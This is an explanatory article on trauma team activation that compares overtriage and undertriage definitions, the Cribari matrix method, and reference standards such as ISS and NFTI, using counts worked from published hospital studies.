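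The panel also made exceptions. It kept a motorcycle criterion with a likelihood ratio of only 1.0 to 1.2 because the figure came from a single study, and the panel did not remove criteria based on one study. It broadened this criterion to cover riders thrown from motorcycles, other vehicles, or horses. Low falls in older adults had ratios of 1.2 to 1.9. The panel worried that including them would cause overtriage, so it left them to the crew's judgment and added the condition of significant head impact. Pregnancy is on the list even though it does not necessarily make serious injury more likely, because the mother and unborn child may need care that only some trauma centers can provide.

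### A higher blood pressure cut-off for older adults

When a criterion is a measurement, a panel can also trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off, as the 2021 guideline does for patients aged 65 and over. Half of seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centers, and a systolic pressure below 90 identifies only 4 to 5 percent of the seriously injured in this age group. Buljo and colleagues note that vital signs work poorly here partly because older patients more often take drugs such as beta blockers, which can mask the body's response to an injury.

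Raising the cut-off to 110 increases sensitivity to between 13 and 29 percent, and specificity is between 83 and 93 percent. Among 1,000 injured older adults, of whom 100 are seriously injured, the lower cut-off would identify four or five of the 100. The higher one would identify 13 to 29, but it would also flag 63 to 153 of the other 900.

The 2011 guideline already noted that a systolic blood pressure below 110 "might represent shock" in an older patient, but it listed this among the special considerations, for which a capable hospital without a trauma center could be an acceptable destination. The 2021 panel made it a red criterion, so these patients should now go to the highest-level trauma center available. The panel kept the cut-off at 90 for younger adults because a higher one would raise sensitivity only modestly and lower specificity. Even with the change, this criterion alone misses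 at least 71 percent of seriously injured older adults, so the other criteria are still needed.

### The hospital's criteria

Hospitals face the same tradeoff when they decide whom the full trauma team should meet. The full list of eight criteria that the American College of Surgeons requires for the highest tier is:

1. Confirmed systolic pressure below 90 at any time in an adult, or low pressure for age in a child
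2. A gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen
3. A Glasgow Coma Scale score below 9 that staff attribute to trauma
4. Transfer from another hospital with an ongoing need for blood transfusion
5. Intubation in the field, for a patient who comes directly to the trauma center
6. Respiratory compromise or need for an emergency airway
7. Transfer from another hospital with ongoing respiratory compromise
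8. The emergency physician's discretion

The list had six criteria when Tignanelli et al. (2018) studied it. It is much narrower than the field guideline, which a patient meets with any penetrating wound to the torso or an inability to follow commands. It has no mechanism criterion, although hospitals may add their own.

The physician's discretion covers patients whom the other seven criteria miss. The patient in the previous section with a stab wound to the thigh has no gunshot wound and may have a normal blood pressure, so a hospital using only this list would depend on a physician to call the full team. Discretion can also cause many false alarms. In the Norwegian data, staff often activated the team on their own judgment for patients who met no criterion, and hardly any of those patients had severe injuries.

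### How tiers make a false alarm cheaper

A hospital with two tiers can send a small team to patients whose risk is too low to justify a full team. The American College of Surgeons lets each hospital set the response time for surgical evaluations below the highest tier. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, surgeons must reach a "red" patient within 15 minutes but have six hours to reach a "yellow" one, although most surgeons arrive within 30 minutes.

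Stavanger University Hospital in Norway measured how much staff time a second, smaller trauma team saved. From 2009, the full team of 13 went to patients who met a physiological or anatomical criterion, or at least two mechanism or comorbidity criteria. Patients who met only one mechanism or comorbidity criterion got a team of four. The researchers counted half an hour for each team member, so a false alarm used 6.5 hours of skilled staff time with the full team and 2 hours with the small one.

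*Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* reports that the share of major trauma patients not met by a trauma team fell from 28.4 to 19.1 percent. Overtriage rose from 61.5 to 71.6 percent of activations, but the average skilled staff time spent on each overtriaged patient fell from 6.5 to 3.5 hours. As a result, the time spent on overtriaged patients for every major trauma patient fell slightly, from 7.4 to 7.1 hours.

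This can be sensible because a false alarm takes up fewer skilled hours with the small team, so the threshold for calling it is lower. Suppose that a miss is as bad as four full-team false alarms, or 26 skilled hours. The cost formula then gives a threshold of 20 percent for the full team but 2 / (2 + 26), or about 7 percent, for the small team. Of the 290 patients whom the small team met, 40 (14 percent) had major trauma. As a group, their risk was too low for a full team but well above the threshold for a small one.

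This assumes that a small team prevents as much harm as a full one, which is optimistic even though the small team could quickly call the rest. The study also counts those 40 patients as correctly triaged. If only a full team counts as correct triage, Stavanger undertriaged 75 of 183 major trauma patients after the change, or 41 percent. The patients before and after the change also differed; for instance, more of the later patients had fallen, and fewer had seen an anesthetist before reaching the hospital.

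### Tightening the criteria

Some hospitals have recently narrowed their criteria to reduce overtriage. For example, Mayo Clinic's *New TTA criteria simplify trauma patient leveling and reduce workflow interruptions* (2026) reports that the clinic removed high-voltage electrocution as a separate criterion and adopted the College's Glasgow Coma Scale cut-off of a score below 9. The program's manager recalls full activations that brought several specialists to a patient with minimal injuries, and says the clinic wants to avoid taking staff from more critical patients.

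The Swiss simulation gives some reason for caution about the lower cut-off. Changing it from below 14 to below 9 would have avoided 28 needless activations but missed nine additional severely injured patients. That is about three needless activations avoided per additional miss, so the change would not be worthwhile if misses are weighted 4 to 1 against needless activations. However, the Swiss hospital had a single list for calling its team, whereas the Mayo Clinic's lower tier may catch some of the patients who no longer qualify for the full team.

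*Modifying Trauma Team Activation Criteria to Increase Rates of Appropriate Triage* (Knapp, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared triage before and after a hospital simplified its criteria. Physician's Weekly reports that overtriage fell from 57.0 to 45.7 percent, while undertriage rose from 3.2 to 4.9 percent (P = 0.05). It does not give the denominators for these rates.

The undertriage rate rose by about half, although the summary describes it as unchanged. A P value on the usual borderline of significance is poor evidence that the rate stayed the same. The new rate is still just under 5 percent, so the change looks successful against the College's old target. Whether it was a good trade depends on how many needless activations the hospital avoided for each additional miss, which can't be calculated from percentages without denominators.

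## Calculating the two error rates with the matrix method

Most hospitals measure the accuracy of trauma team activation with the matrix method, often called the Cribari matrix. *Avoiding Cribari gridlock 2*, a study of 38 American trauma centers, describes it as the current standard. The method uses the two-by-two table from the first section, which sorts patients by whether they received a full activation and whether their trauma was major or minor.

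Matrix overtriage is the share of full activations that went to patients with minor trauma. Matrix undertriage is the share of patients without a full activation who had major trauma. This differs from the share of major trauma patients whom the hospital missed, so a hospital can meet the 5 percent limit on matrix undertriage while missing nearly half of its severely injured patients.

### Filling in the table

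An evaluator must first decide which patients to include. The American College of Surgeons' 2014 manual recommends the patient definition in the National Trauma Data Standard, a common set of rules for trauma registries, but accepts that states and regions define a trauma patient differently. Studies also differ in which patients they include. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) included only adults admitted to a Level I center in Ohio. Its data therefore leave out patients who got the full trauma team and went home the same day, which makes overtriage look lower than it was.

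The evaluator then sorts the patients by the team that met them. The College's original matrix has three rows, for the highest level of activation, a middle level and no activation. If staff upgrade a patient's activation, the hospital needs a rule for which row to use. The Fresno hospital that Davis and colleagues studied used the highest level the patient reached, so a patient whose full team came late still counted as correctly triaged.

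The next step is to sort patients by severity. The manual lets each hospital define major injury, preferably using data already in its registry, and most use an ISS above 15. These are the counts for the Ohio hospital, where a "consultation" means a trauma specialist saw the patient without a team activation. The figures for minor trauma come from subtraction.

| Response | Minor trauma | Major trauma | Total |
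|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 203 | 202 | 405 |
| Partial activation | 495 | 145 | 640 |
| Consultation only | 813 | 218 | 1,031 |
| Total | 1,511 | 565 | 2,076 |

The two rates are:

- Overtriage = minor trauma with full activation / all full activations = 203 / 405 = 50.1 percent
- Undertriage = major trauma without full activation / all patients without full activation = (145 + 218) / (640 + 1,031) = 363 / 1,671 = 21.7 percent

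With the cell letters from the first section, overtriage is b/(a + b), or one minus PPV, and undertriage is c/(c + d), the false omission rate. The matrix method counts a partial activation for a patient with major trauma as a miss, so 145 of the 363 undertriaged patients had a team waiting for them.

Under the College's manual, staff should review the potential errors every month and calculate the rates only after confirming which cases were errors. The Ohio figures come straight from the registry without such a review. Rates from two hospitals are hard to compare if only one of them removed the excusable cases first.

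### Other denominators for the same errors

Many researchers instead divide the missed patients by all severely injured patients, which gives c/(a + c), or one minus sensitivity. Dunham and colleagues call this the Peng method. For the Ohio hospital, it gives an undertriage rate of 64.2 percent (363 of 565), three times the matrix rate. The corresponding definition of overtriage is b/(b + d), or one minus specificity, which is 13.4 percent (203 of 1,511). The hospital could truthfully report either these rates or the matrix rates of 50 percent overtriage and 22 percent undertriage.

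Research on field triage and on prediction models often uses sensitivity and specificity. *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* uses them to judge whether ambulances took children to the right hospital. However, it doesn't count a child as overtriaged if the Level I center admitted the child to a general emergency ward without activating its team. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* uses them to compare two statistical models on American and Swedish registry data.

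Some hospitals use another denominator. The Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) describes a manual calculation alongside the matrix. Staff count the patients who met the hospital's activation criteria and calculate the share who got no activation. In the department's example, five of 100 such patients got none, so undertriage is 5 percent.

This calculation measures whether staff follow the criteria, but not how well the criteria identify severely injured patients. A severely injured patient who met none of the criteria appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator. In Fresno, staff complied with the criteria 99 percent of the time, yet matrix undertriage was 24 percent.

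Readers of a triage study should first check each rate's denominator, because the names of these rates do not reliably indicate their formulas. Medical Algorithms, an online calculator, labels matrix undertriage the "false negative rate", which normally means one minus sensitivity. The same problem occurs outside trauma care. In *Letters to the Editor*, Ebell and Barry answer readers who had objected to their use of "false-positive rate" for b/(a + b). They acknowledge that textbooks use the term for b/(b + d) and explain that they knew of no common name for the rate they meant.

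### What the 5 percent limit allows among 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 injured patients, of whom 100 are severely injured, and exactly meets both limits, with 5 percent undertriage and 35 percent overtriage. Let A be the number of full activations. If overtriage is a share of activations, the other 65 percent of activations are for severely injured patients, so 0.65A severely injured patients receive full activations.

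If undertriage means one minus sensitivity, the hospital misses five severely injured patients and catches 95. The number of activations follows:

0.65A = 95

A = 95 / 0.65 ≈ 146

About 51 of these activations are unnecessary, so the hospital correctly withholds the full team from 849 of the 900 patients without severe injury, a specificity of about 94 percent.

Few triage rules come close to that combination. In the Swedish data in the previous section, the physiological criteria alone had about that specificity but caught fewer than half of the severely injured patients.

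If undertriage means the matrix rate, the hospital misses 100 − 0.65A severely injured patients, and this number must be 5 percent of the 1,000 − A patients without a full activation:

100 − 0.65A = 0.05 × (1,000 − A)

100 − 0.65A = 50 − 0.05A

50 = 0.60A

A ≈ 83

The hospital now catches about 54 of the 100 severely injured patients and misses about 46. Those 46 are only 5 percent of the 917 patients without a full activation, because most of the 917 have minor injuries.

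The definition of overtriage matters just as much. If the 35 percent limit is a share of the patients without severe injury, as in the 2021 field guideline, the hospital may activate the full team needlessly for 315 of those 900 patients.

| What the limits apply to | Full activations | Severe, caught | Severe, missed | Needless activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of severely injured patients; 35% of full activations | 146 | 95 | 5 | 51 |
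| 5% of patients without full activation; 35% of full activations (matrix) | 83 | 54 | 46 | 29 |
| 5% of severely injured patients; 35% of patients without severe injury | 410 | 95 | 5 | 315 |

The share of severely injured patients that a hospital can miss within the matrix limits also depends on prevalence. If a share p of all patients is severely injured, the same algebra shows that a hospital that just meets both limits calls a full activation for (p − 0.05) / 0.60 of all patients. It misses about 19 percent of the severely injured when they make up 20 percent of patients, and about 10 percent when they make up 30 percent. The share missed equals the 5 percent matrix rate only when about 41 percent of patients are severely injured.

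A hospital where no more than 5 percent of patients are severely injured could meet the undertriage limit without ever activating the full team, so the limit can't protect its severely injured patients.

A short formula connects the two undertriage rates:

matrix undertriage = share of severely injured patients missed × (number severely injured / number without full activation)

In the example, that is 46 percent × (100 / 917), or 5 percent. The matrix rate therefore changes with the number of patients without a full activation, even when a hospital misses the same share of its severely injured patients.

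### Counting the patients nobody worried about

Two Norwegian studies show how far apart the rates can get. Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009), in *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, studied 4,659 patients at Ullevål University Hospital in Oslo, including only those who had a trauma team activation or a severe injury. Their definition of severe injury was broader than an ISS above 15 and included penetrating wounds, more than two days of intensive care, and death within 30 days. Nordgarden, Odland and colleagues (2018), in *Undertriage of major trauma patients at a university hospital*, instead started from all 30,444 patients with an injury code at Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen in 2013. Both hospitals had a single-tier team.

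The table compares Oslo and Bergen with the Ohio hospital and with the six Swedish hospitals that Holmberg and colleagues studied. The matrix rates for Oslo and Bergen are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Severely injured patients missed | Share of severely injured | Share of patients without full activation (matrix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunham and colleagues, Ohio | 363 | 64.2% of 565 | 21.7% of 1,671 |
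| Holmberg and colleagues, Sweden | 47 | 28.8% of 163 | 11.2% of 421 |
| Nordgarden and colleagues, Bergen | 10 | 10.5% of 95 | 0.03% of 30,075 |
| Rehn and colleagues, Oslo | 219 | 9.9% of 2,221 | 100% of 219 |

The Oslo and Bergen hospitals each missed about one in ten of their severely injured patients, but their matrix undertriage rates are 100 percent and 0.03 percent. The Oslo study left out every patient who had minor injuries and no trauma team activation, so all the remaining patients without an activation were misses. The Bergen study included 30,065 such patients, so its ten misses were only 0.03 percent of the patients without an activation. No hospital would calculate a matrix rate from the Oslo data, but registries that include only some of these patients produce rates that look reasonable and still depend on which patients were included.

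This is also why Norwegian researchers calculate overtriage as one minus PPV. The more conventional statistical definition, one minus specificity, requires the number of patients with minor injuries who were treated without a trauma team. Rehn and colleagues point out that this group is large and hard to define, and that including it would strongly bias the result. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* gives the same reason for using one minus PPV in Stavanger.

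The Bergen counts support calculating overtriage as a share of activations, as the Norwegian definition does. Of the 369 activations there, 284 were for patients without severe injury, so overtriage was 77 percent. One minus specificity gives 0.9 percent, which would suggest that the hospital had almost no overtriage even though it called its whole team needlessly about three times out of four.

Even 30,065 is a doubtful count of people with minor injuries. The injury codes used for it also cover poisonings and complications of surgery, and some of the patients were in departments such as dermatology and rheumatology. Nordgarden and colleagues excluded these groups when they searched for missed patients but left them in the table's totals. This didn't affect their undertriage rate, which doesn't use cell d.

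The same argument counts against the matrix formula for undertriage, c/(c + d), because it also depends on the number of patients with minor injuries and no team. The Norwegian studies avoid this problem for both rates by calculating overtriage as one minus PPV and undertriage as one minus sensitivity, neither of which uses cell d.

Hospitals still have to find the missed patients in cell c, which can take a lot of work. Nordgarden and colleagues filtered the Bergen admissions by department and diagnosis, then read 2,579 medical records to find patients whom the trauma team should have met. Because of a coding error, the filter missed one of the ten, and they knew of the case only because it was already in the local trauma registry. If a registry also misses such patients, the calculated undertriage rate will be too low whichever denominator the hospital chooses.

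### When the two rates move in opposite directions

A change in triage criteria can alter an error rate's denominator as well as the number of misses. Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019), in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, evaluated new rules for calling trauma teams at five Swedish hospitals serving 1.2 million people. The TRAUMALERT study ran from August 2016 to November 2017. The new rules removed most mechanism-of-injury criteria for calling a limited team. They kept those with better evidence, such as a fall of at least 5 meters, and a few obvious ones, such as ejection from a vehicle.

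The researchers wanted to randomize patients but thought it impossible to get prior consent from each one, as the ethics board required. They instead compared equal periods before and after each hospital adopted the new rules, which the hospitals did at different times. After exclusions, 1,882 patients remained. The researchers expected the new rules to shrink the denominator of the matrix rate, so they also calculated the share of patients with an ISS above 15 who did not get a full activation.

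| | Former criteria | New criteria | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,187 | 695 | |
| Limited activations | 988 | 531 | |
| Overtriage, share of full activations | 71.3% (107 of 150) | 72.2% (104 of 144) | 0.866 |
| Matrix undertriage | 4.8% (50 of 1,037) | 7.1% (39 of 551) | 0.063 |
| Share of severely injured patients missed | 53.8% (50 of 93) | 49.4% (39 of 79) | 0.565 |

Undertriage rose by nearly half when calculated with the matrix method, from just within the 5 percent limit to well above it, but fell slightly when measured as the share of severely injured patients who were missed. Neither change was statistically significant.

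The denominator explains the contradiction. Limited activations fell by 46 percent, and 88 percent of that reduction was in patients with an ISS of 0 to 2, who were barely injured. The Swedish trauma registry includes anyone who gets a full or limited team, but otherwise only patients who score above 15 on the New Injury Severity Score. So a patient with a few bruises who would have had a limited team under the old rules got no team under the new ones and was not entered in the registry.

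If the number of patients without a full activation had stayed at 1,037, the 39 misses under the new criteria would have given a rate of 3.8 percent. The hospitals' matrix rate got worse largely because they stopped calling teams for people who didn't need them, which was the purpose of the reform.

The same thing happened with low falls. Hospitals missed 18 severely injured patients with low falls in each period, but the number of low-fall patients in the registry dropped from 164 to 85, so the share missed rose from 11 to 21 percent.

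The evidence is too weak to conclude that the new criteria caught a larger share of severely injured patients. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the share missed runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 11. The patients also differed, since 7.8 percent had penetrating injuries under the new criteria, compared with 2.4 percent before. A stab wound is easier for a crew to recognize than bleeding inside the skull, so this difference alone could have lowered the share missed.

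The hospital in Västerås also changed who did the triage. Ambulance staff chose the team before the reform, and a senior nurse at the hospital chose it afterwards, as at the other four hospitals. When Linder and colleagues excluded Västerås, both undertriage measures rose, the matrix rate from 5.9 to 7.6 percent (P = 0.281) and the share of severely injured patients missed from 53.7 to 67.6 percent (P = 0.168).

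Linder and colleagues see the same trend in these four hospitals as in all five, with stable undertriage. That is a generous reading, because undertriage in the four hospitals rose by 14 points. The increase may be chance, since there were so few severely injured patients, but the four hospitals are the cleaner comparison, and their results do not support the claim that undertriage was stable.

The study's conclusion that the new criteria are safe is therefore weaker than its conclusion that they save work. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a doubling of matrix undertriage from 4 to 8 percent, and they acknowledge they may have missed a smaller increase. Deaths within 30 days did not change significantly either, but the whole study had only 69 deaths.

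About half of the hospitals' severely injured patients were not met by a full trauma team, whichever criteria the hospitals used. The undertriage rate calculated with the matrix method was 4.8 percent under the former criteria, which met the College's limit. Patients aged 60 and over had nearly three times the odds of being undertriaged.

### The case against the undertriage formula

Linder and colleagues, citing a 2016 article by Peng and Xiang, call the denominator's influence an inherent error of the matrix method. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children, reports the related criticism that the matrix underestimates undertriage when many patients have minor injuries. Only 0.07 percent of the children in that study died, so its researchers used the false-negative and false-positive rates instead. They applied the College's limits of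 5 and 35 percent to those rates and looked for the cutoff that exceeded the limits by the least.

The matrix method gives the former Swedish criteria an undertriage rate of 4.8 percent, even though 50 of 93 severely injured patients went without a full team. A trauma director who sees that figure on a quarterly report has no obvious reason to look further. A hospital can also lower its rate by registering more patients with trivial injuries, or by sending limited teams to more people who don't need them, and neither helps a severely injured patient.

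According to Davis and colleagues, many trauma centers use the matrix because it is simple and the alternatives take more labor. The registry already holds the activation level and the ISS, and Washington State's guidance describes the matrix as a standard report that the registry software can produce. These are reasons to use the table, but not the undertriage formula, because the share of severely injured patients missed can be calculated from cells a and c of the same table with no extra work.

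A better argument for the matrix rate is that hospital staff can use it to estimate how likely a patient who arrives without a full activation is to have a severe injury. At the Ohio hospital, more than one in five of these patients did, which is a good reason to examine them quickly. A reviewer can also use the rate to estimate how many records they would have to read to find one miss. Its dependence on prevalence is not a defect for these purposes, because staff must examine the patients their hospital actually receives.

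Linder and colleagues consider the alternative measure, the share of severely injured patients missed, more robust for following triage over time, but note that nobody has defined an acceptable level for it. Other researchers apply the 5 percent limit to it. Dunham and colleagues pooled seven studies that allowed this calculation, and none met the limit. The average share missed was 52.2 percent, with a range from 15.3 to 84.6 percent.

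If every hospital fails by such a wide margin, a 5 percent limit on this rate does little to distinguish good hospitals from bad ones. That is a reason to set a new limit for this rate rather than to keep measuring something else.

Dunham and colleagues also object to putting all patients with an ISS of 16 or more into one denominator. In their data, 24.8 percent of those who got a full activation died in the hospital, compared with 5.5 percent of those who did not get one, so the two groups may have had quite different needs. This is a fair doubt about the ISS, but it doesn't favor the matrix formula, because the same 363 patients are in the numerator of both rates. If many of them never needed a full team, both rates are too high.

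The matrix is easier to defend as a way to find cases than as a way to score hospitals. The College's manual introduces it as a simple method for identifying potential errors. That use doesn't depend on the denominator, because cells b and c contain the patients whose records staff should read. The denominator becomes a problem when a hospital turns cell c into a percentage and compares it with 5 percent.

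The American College of Surgeons now requires an audit filter but gives no formula for either rate in it, so the College has not settled which percentage it wants. If a hospital publishes all the counts in its table, anyone can calculate either rate.

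## Deciding afterwards who needed the trauma team

To count overtriage and undertriage, evaluators need a reference standard, a test they apply afterwards to decide whether a patient needed the full trauma team. Most hospitals use an ISS of 16 or more. A hospital that switches to another standard will report different error rates even if its staff treat every patient as before.

### Injuries, treatment and death as standards

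The ISS measures how badly a patient is injured, which is only loosely related to what the patient needs on arrival. Davis and colleagues cite a 1990 review of 814 consecutive patients at a Level I trauma center, which counted surgery, fluid replacement and invasive monitoring of the brain as interventions. In that review, 28 percent of the patients who needed an intervention had an ISS below 15, and 17 percent of the patients with an ISS of 14 or more needed no intervention.

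Evaluators can instead judge need by the treatment a patient received, such as blood transfusion, emergency surgery or a long stay in intensive care. Treatment is closer to what a trauma team is for, but it shows what staff did, which may differ from what the patient needed. A hospital that sends more people to intensive care will appear to have more patients who needed the team. Lossius and colleagues warn that including such measures makes a definition specific to one trauma system and harder to reproduce elsewhere.

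Treatment also depends partly on triage. Suppose a standard counts only operations that begin within 90 minutes. A patient might reach the operating room in an hour with a full team waiting, but in two hours without one. The standard would then count this patient as needing the team only if the team was there.

Death is the hardest outcome to dispute, but a standard based on death leaves out everyone whom fast treatment saved and includes people whom no team could have saved.

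The choice of definition can change the result more than tenfold. At the Ohio hospital from the previous section, 1,031 patients saw a trauma specialist without a team activation. Dunham and colleagues counted the misses among them in several ways, treating discharge to a hospice as a death.

| What counts as a miss | Patients | Share of the 1,031 |
|---|---|---|
| ISS of 16 or more | 218 | 21.1% |
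| ISS of 16 or more, and death, at least two days in intensive care or more than five days in the hospital | 101 | 9.8% |
| ISS of 16 or more, and death | 15 | 1.5% |

Of the 15 who died, 14 were at least 70 years old or had a preexisting medical condition. Dunham and colleagues doubt that a trauma team would have changed the outcome for such patients, and the study can't show whether it would have.

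### The same patients under eight definitions

Lossius and colleagues applied eight definitions of major trauma to the same 1,384 patients, admitted to Stavanger University Hospital from 2004 to 2008. Some definitions use the New Injury Severity Score, which adds the squares of the three worst injuries wherever they are in the body. In the Australian example from the first section, the bruised brain would count as well as the torn artery, raising the score from 29 to 34.

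In the table, "penetrating" means a penetrating injury to the head, neck, trunk or upper part of a limb. "Intensive care" means more than two days in intensive care, or a transfer to another hospital within two days with a breathing tube still in place. Undertriage is the share of major trauma patients who were not met by a trauma team, and overtriage is the share of team activations that were for patients without major trauma.

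| Definition of major trauma | Patients | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS above 15 | 470 | 23.4% | 66.9% |
| ISS above 15, death within 30 days or penetrating | 515 | 22.9% | 63.5% |
| Any of those, or intensive care | 539 | 23.6% | 62.2% |
| New ISS above 15 | 585 | 28.4% | 61.5% |
| New ISS above 15, death within 30 days or penetrating | 629 | 27.7% | 58.2% |
| Any of those, or intensive care | 641 | 27.8% | 57.5% |
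| Death within 30 days or penetrating | 132 | 12.9% | 89.4% |
| Death within 30 days, penetrating or intensive care | 313 | 15.3% | 75.7% |

Adding deaths, penetrating injuries and intensive care to a definition of major trauma based on a severity score hardly changed undertriage. Dropping the score changed both undertriage and overtriage a great deal, partly because the number of team activations, about 1,090, was the same under every definition. If only 132 patients had major trauma, overtriage would have been about 88 percent even if the team had met all of them.

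Lossius and colleagues concluded that the two scores did not differ significantly because their 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped. That test is too cautious for two definitions applied to the same people. Everyone with an ISS above 15 also has a New ISS above 15, so the newer score only adds patients, in this case 115 who had several bad injuries in one body region. The percentages imply that no trauma team met about 56 of them, or 49 percent, which is about twice the 23 percent among the original 470. This supports the researchers' recommendation to use the newer score, perhaps more strongly than their significance test does.

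A standard based on need can also be much broader than the ISS. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* (Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,754 injured adults at 12 major trauma centers in Germany and Switzerland and compared the ISS with a German list of criteria for needing the trauma team. A patient has to meet only one of the criteria, which include a single grade 4 injury, more than 24 hours in intensive care, a chest tube and one reading of low blood oxygen. The overtriage figures below are calculated from the published counts.

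| Standard | Patients who needed the team | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS of 16 or more | 261 | 15.3% (40 patients) | 77.3% of activations |
| At least one criterion on the list | 764 | 35.9% (274 patients) | 49.7% of activations |

Under the broader standard, the same triage decisions look much worse at catching patients but much better at avoiding needless activations. The 274 missed patients had a median ISS of only 4, and 72 percent of them never went to intensive care. Düsing and colleagues suggest that requiring two criteria instead of one might be necessary. That seems sensible, since one abnormal reading is weak evidence that a patient needed the trauma team.

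Mortality was no higher among the missed patients under either standard. With the ISS, two of the 40 missed patients died within 48 hours. They were 90 and 95 years old and had isolated head injuries. Düsing and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether a trauma team would have improved anyone's outcome.

### The Fresno study

Davis and colleagues tested whether the matrix identifies patients who needed more care than they got. They used the records of 7,031 patients at a Level I trauma center in Fresno, California, from 2013 to 2015. The figures for patients with an ISS below 16 in the lower two rows come from subtraction.

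| Response | ISS below 16 | ISS of 16 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 848 | 1,026 | 1,874 |
| Limited activation | 683 | 378 | 1,061 |
| Consultation | 3,218 | 878 | 4,096 |
| Total | 4,749 | 2,282 | 7,031 |

Matrix overtriage was 45 percent (848 of 1,874) and matrix undertriage was 24 percent (1,256 of 5,157). Measured as a share of all severely injured patients, undertriage was 55 percent. Yet hospital staff had followed the activation criteria for 99 percent of patients.

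The researchers then compared the 2,282 patients with an ISS of 16 or more by the response they got.

| | Full activation | Limited activation | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ISS | 26 | 22 | 19 |
| Median Glasgow Coma Scale score | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Median systolic blood pressure | 104 | 124 | 132 |
| Blood transfusion within 24 hours | 50% | 14% | 2% |
| Abdominal surgery | 24% | 9% | 3% |
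| Surgery through the skull | 13% | 15% | 12% |
| Intensive care | 72% | 51% | 31% |
| Died | 32% | 7% | 3% |

The patients who counted as undertriaged were mostly awake, with normal blood pressure, and far fewer of them died. At least 1,012 of the 1,256 had no abdominal surgery, surgery through the skull or procedure to block a bleeding vessel. Davis and colleagues conclude that the activation criteria identified the patients who needed the full team, and that the ISS wrongly combines two very different groups.

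Their claim that the undertriaged patients needed fewer operations is true of abdominal surgery but not of brain surgery. Surgeons opened the skulls of 160 undertriaged patients (12.7 percent), the same rate as after full activations. It's unclear whether a full activation would have helped them, because the hospital lists trauma surgeons and emergency physicians on its full team but no neurosurgeon.

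The results may also be explained by later care rescuing some patients who did need the team. The senior surgeon reviewed limited activations, and a senior resident or a substitute saw consultation patients within 30 minutes. When staff upgraded a patient, the registry kept only the higher level, so some of the most dangerous initial misses probably ended up in the full-activation group. This would make the remaining undertriaged patients look healthier than everyone staff had originally put on a lower tier.

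The study's data on delays are relevant to both explanations. Of the 58 abdominal operations on undertriaged patients, 44 began within four hours of arrival, and none of those patients had low blood pressure. The researchers judged 11 of the other 14 delays to be justified, for example because surgeons had first tried to avoid operating or the patient had refused consent. They classified one case as a triage error because the patient had low blood pressure but received only a limited activation. That patient reached surgery after 61 minutes, one minute over the limit. Seven of the 160 operations through the skull were late, compared with 13 of 130 after full activations.

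So the hospital treated its undertriaged patients promptly, either because few of them were in danger or because its backup arrangements worked. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without a full team. The Fresno comparison is between stable and unstable patients, and the unstable ones would probably die more often even if triage made no difference.

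The authors are probably right about most of the 1,256 patients, given how few had any of the three procedures. The study is good evidence that an ISS of 16 or more greatly overstates how many patients need a full team on arrival. It is much weaker evidence that undertriage was harmless, especially at hospitals where a surgeon doesn't check each patient within half an hour.

The ISS also misclassified some patients as overtriaged. Of the 848 patients counted as overtriaged, 112 (13 percent) died, compared with 4 percent of the undertriaged. One hundred of the 112 arrived dead, in cardiac arrest, or so close to death that they died during resuscitation. Their ISS stayed low because they died before staff could finish diagnosing their injuries. Counting all 112 activations as justified would cut overtriage from 45 to 39 percent.

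### The Need For Trauma Intervention indicator

American hospitals have a standard based on treatment and death, called the Need For Trauma Intervention. A patient meets it with any one of these:

- A transfusion of red blood cells within four hours of arrival
- A move from the emergency department to the operating room within 90 minutes
- A move from the emergency department to interventional radiology, where doctors can block a bleeding vessel through a catheter
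- A move from the emergency department to intensive care, with a stay there of at least three days
- Mechanical ventilation in the first three days, other than for anesthesia during a procedure
- Death within 60 hours

The Washington State Department of Health leaves interventional radiology off its list, but *Impact of nonphysician, technology-guided alert level selection* (Harrigan, Boremski and colleagues, 2023) includes it.

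The indicator counts the Fresno patients who died before diagnosis, because an early death is enough to meet it. It also counts a patient with a single grade 3 injury (an ISS of 9) who loses enough blood to need a transfusion. But it has the weaknesses of any standard based on treatment.

In *Assessing Effectiveness and Efficiency of Need for Trauma Intervention (NFTI)* (2023), Chin, Alter and colleagues reviewed eight studies with 175,650 patients. They report undertriage of 0.8 percent with the indicator and 7.6 percent with the matrix, and conclude that the indicator measures triage errors more accurately. But a lower rate alone isn't evidence of accuracy, because a standard that counted nobody as needing the team would give an undertriage rate of zero.

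### Combining the indicator with the matrix

The Standardized Triage Assessment Tool counts a triage error only if both the ISS and the indicator show one. A full activation is overtriage only if the patient has a low ISS and meets no item on the indicator. A patient without a full activation is undertriaged only if the ISS is above 15 and the patient meets at least one item.

*Avoiding Cribari gridlock 2* tested the tool on data from 97,282 encounters at 38 American trauma centers for adults and children. Cribari, after whom the matrix is named, co-authored the paper. The researchers compared how strongly each method's classifications were associated with complications, length of stay and discharge to a continuing care facility. They used statistical models that can account for differences between centers, and a strict significance threshold of P < 0.005.

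| | Matrix | Combined tool |
|---|---|---|
| Overtriage | 53.49% | 30.79% |
| Undertriage | 17.19% | 3.55% |

*Avoiding Cribari gridlock 2* reports that the combined tool's classifications had significantly stronger associations with outcomes than the matrix's. The associations were similar only for discharge to continuing care among patients with a full activation. The researchers conclude that the tool "safely and accurately flags fewer cases" for review.

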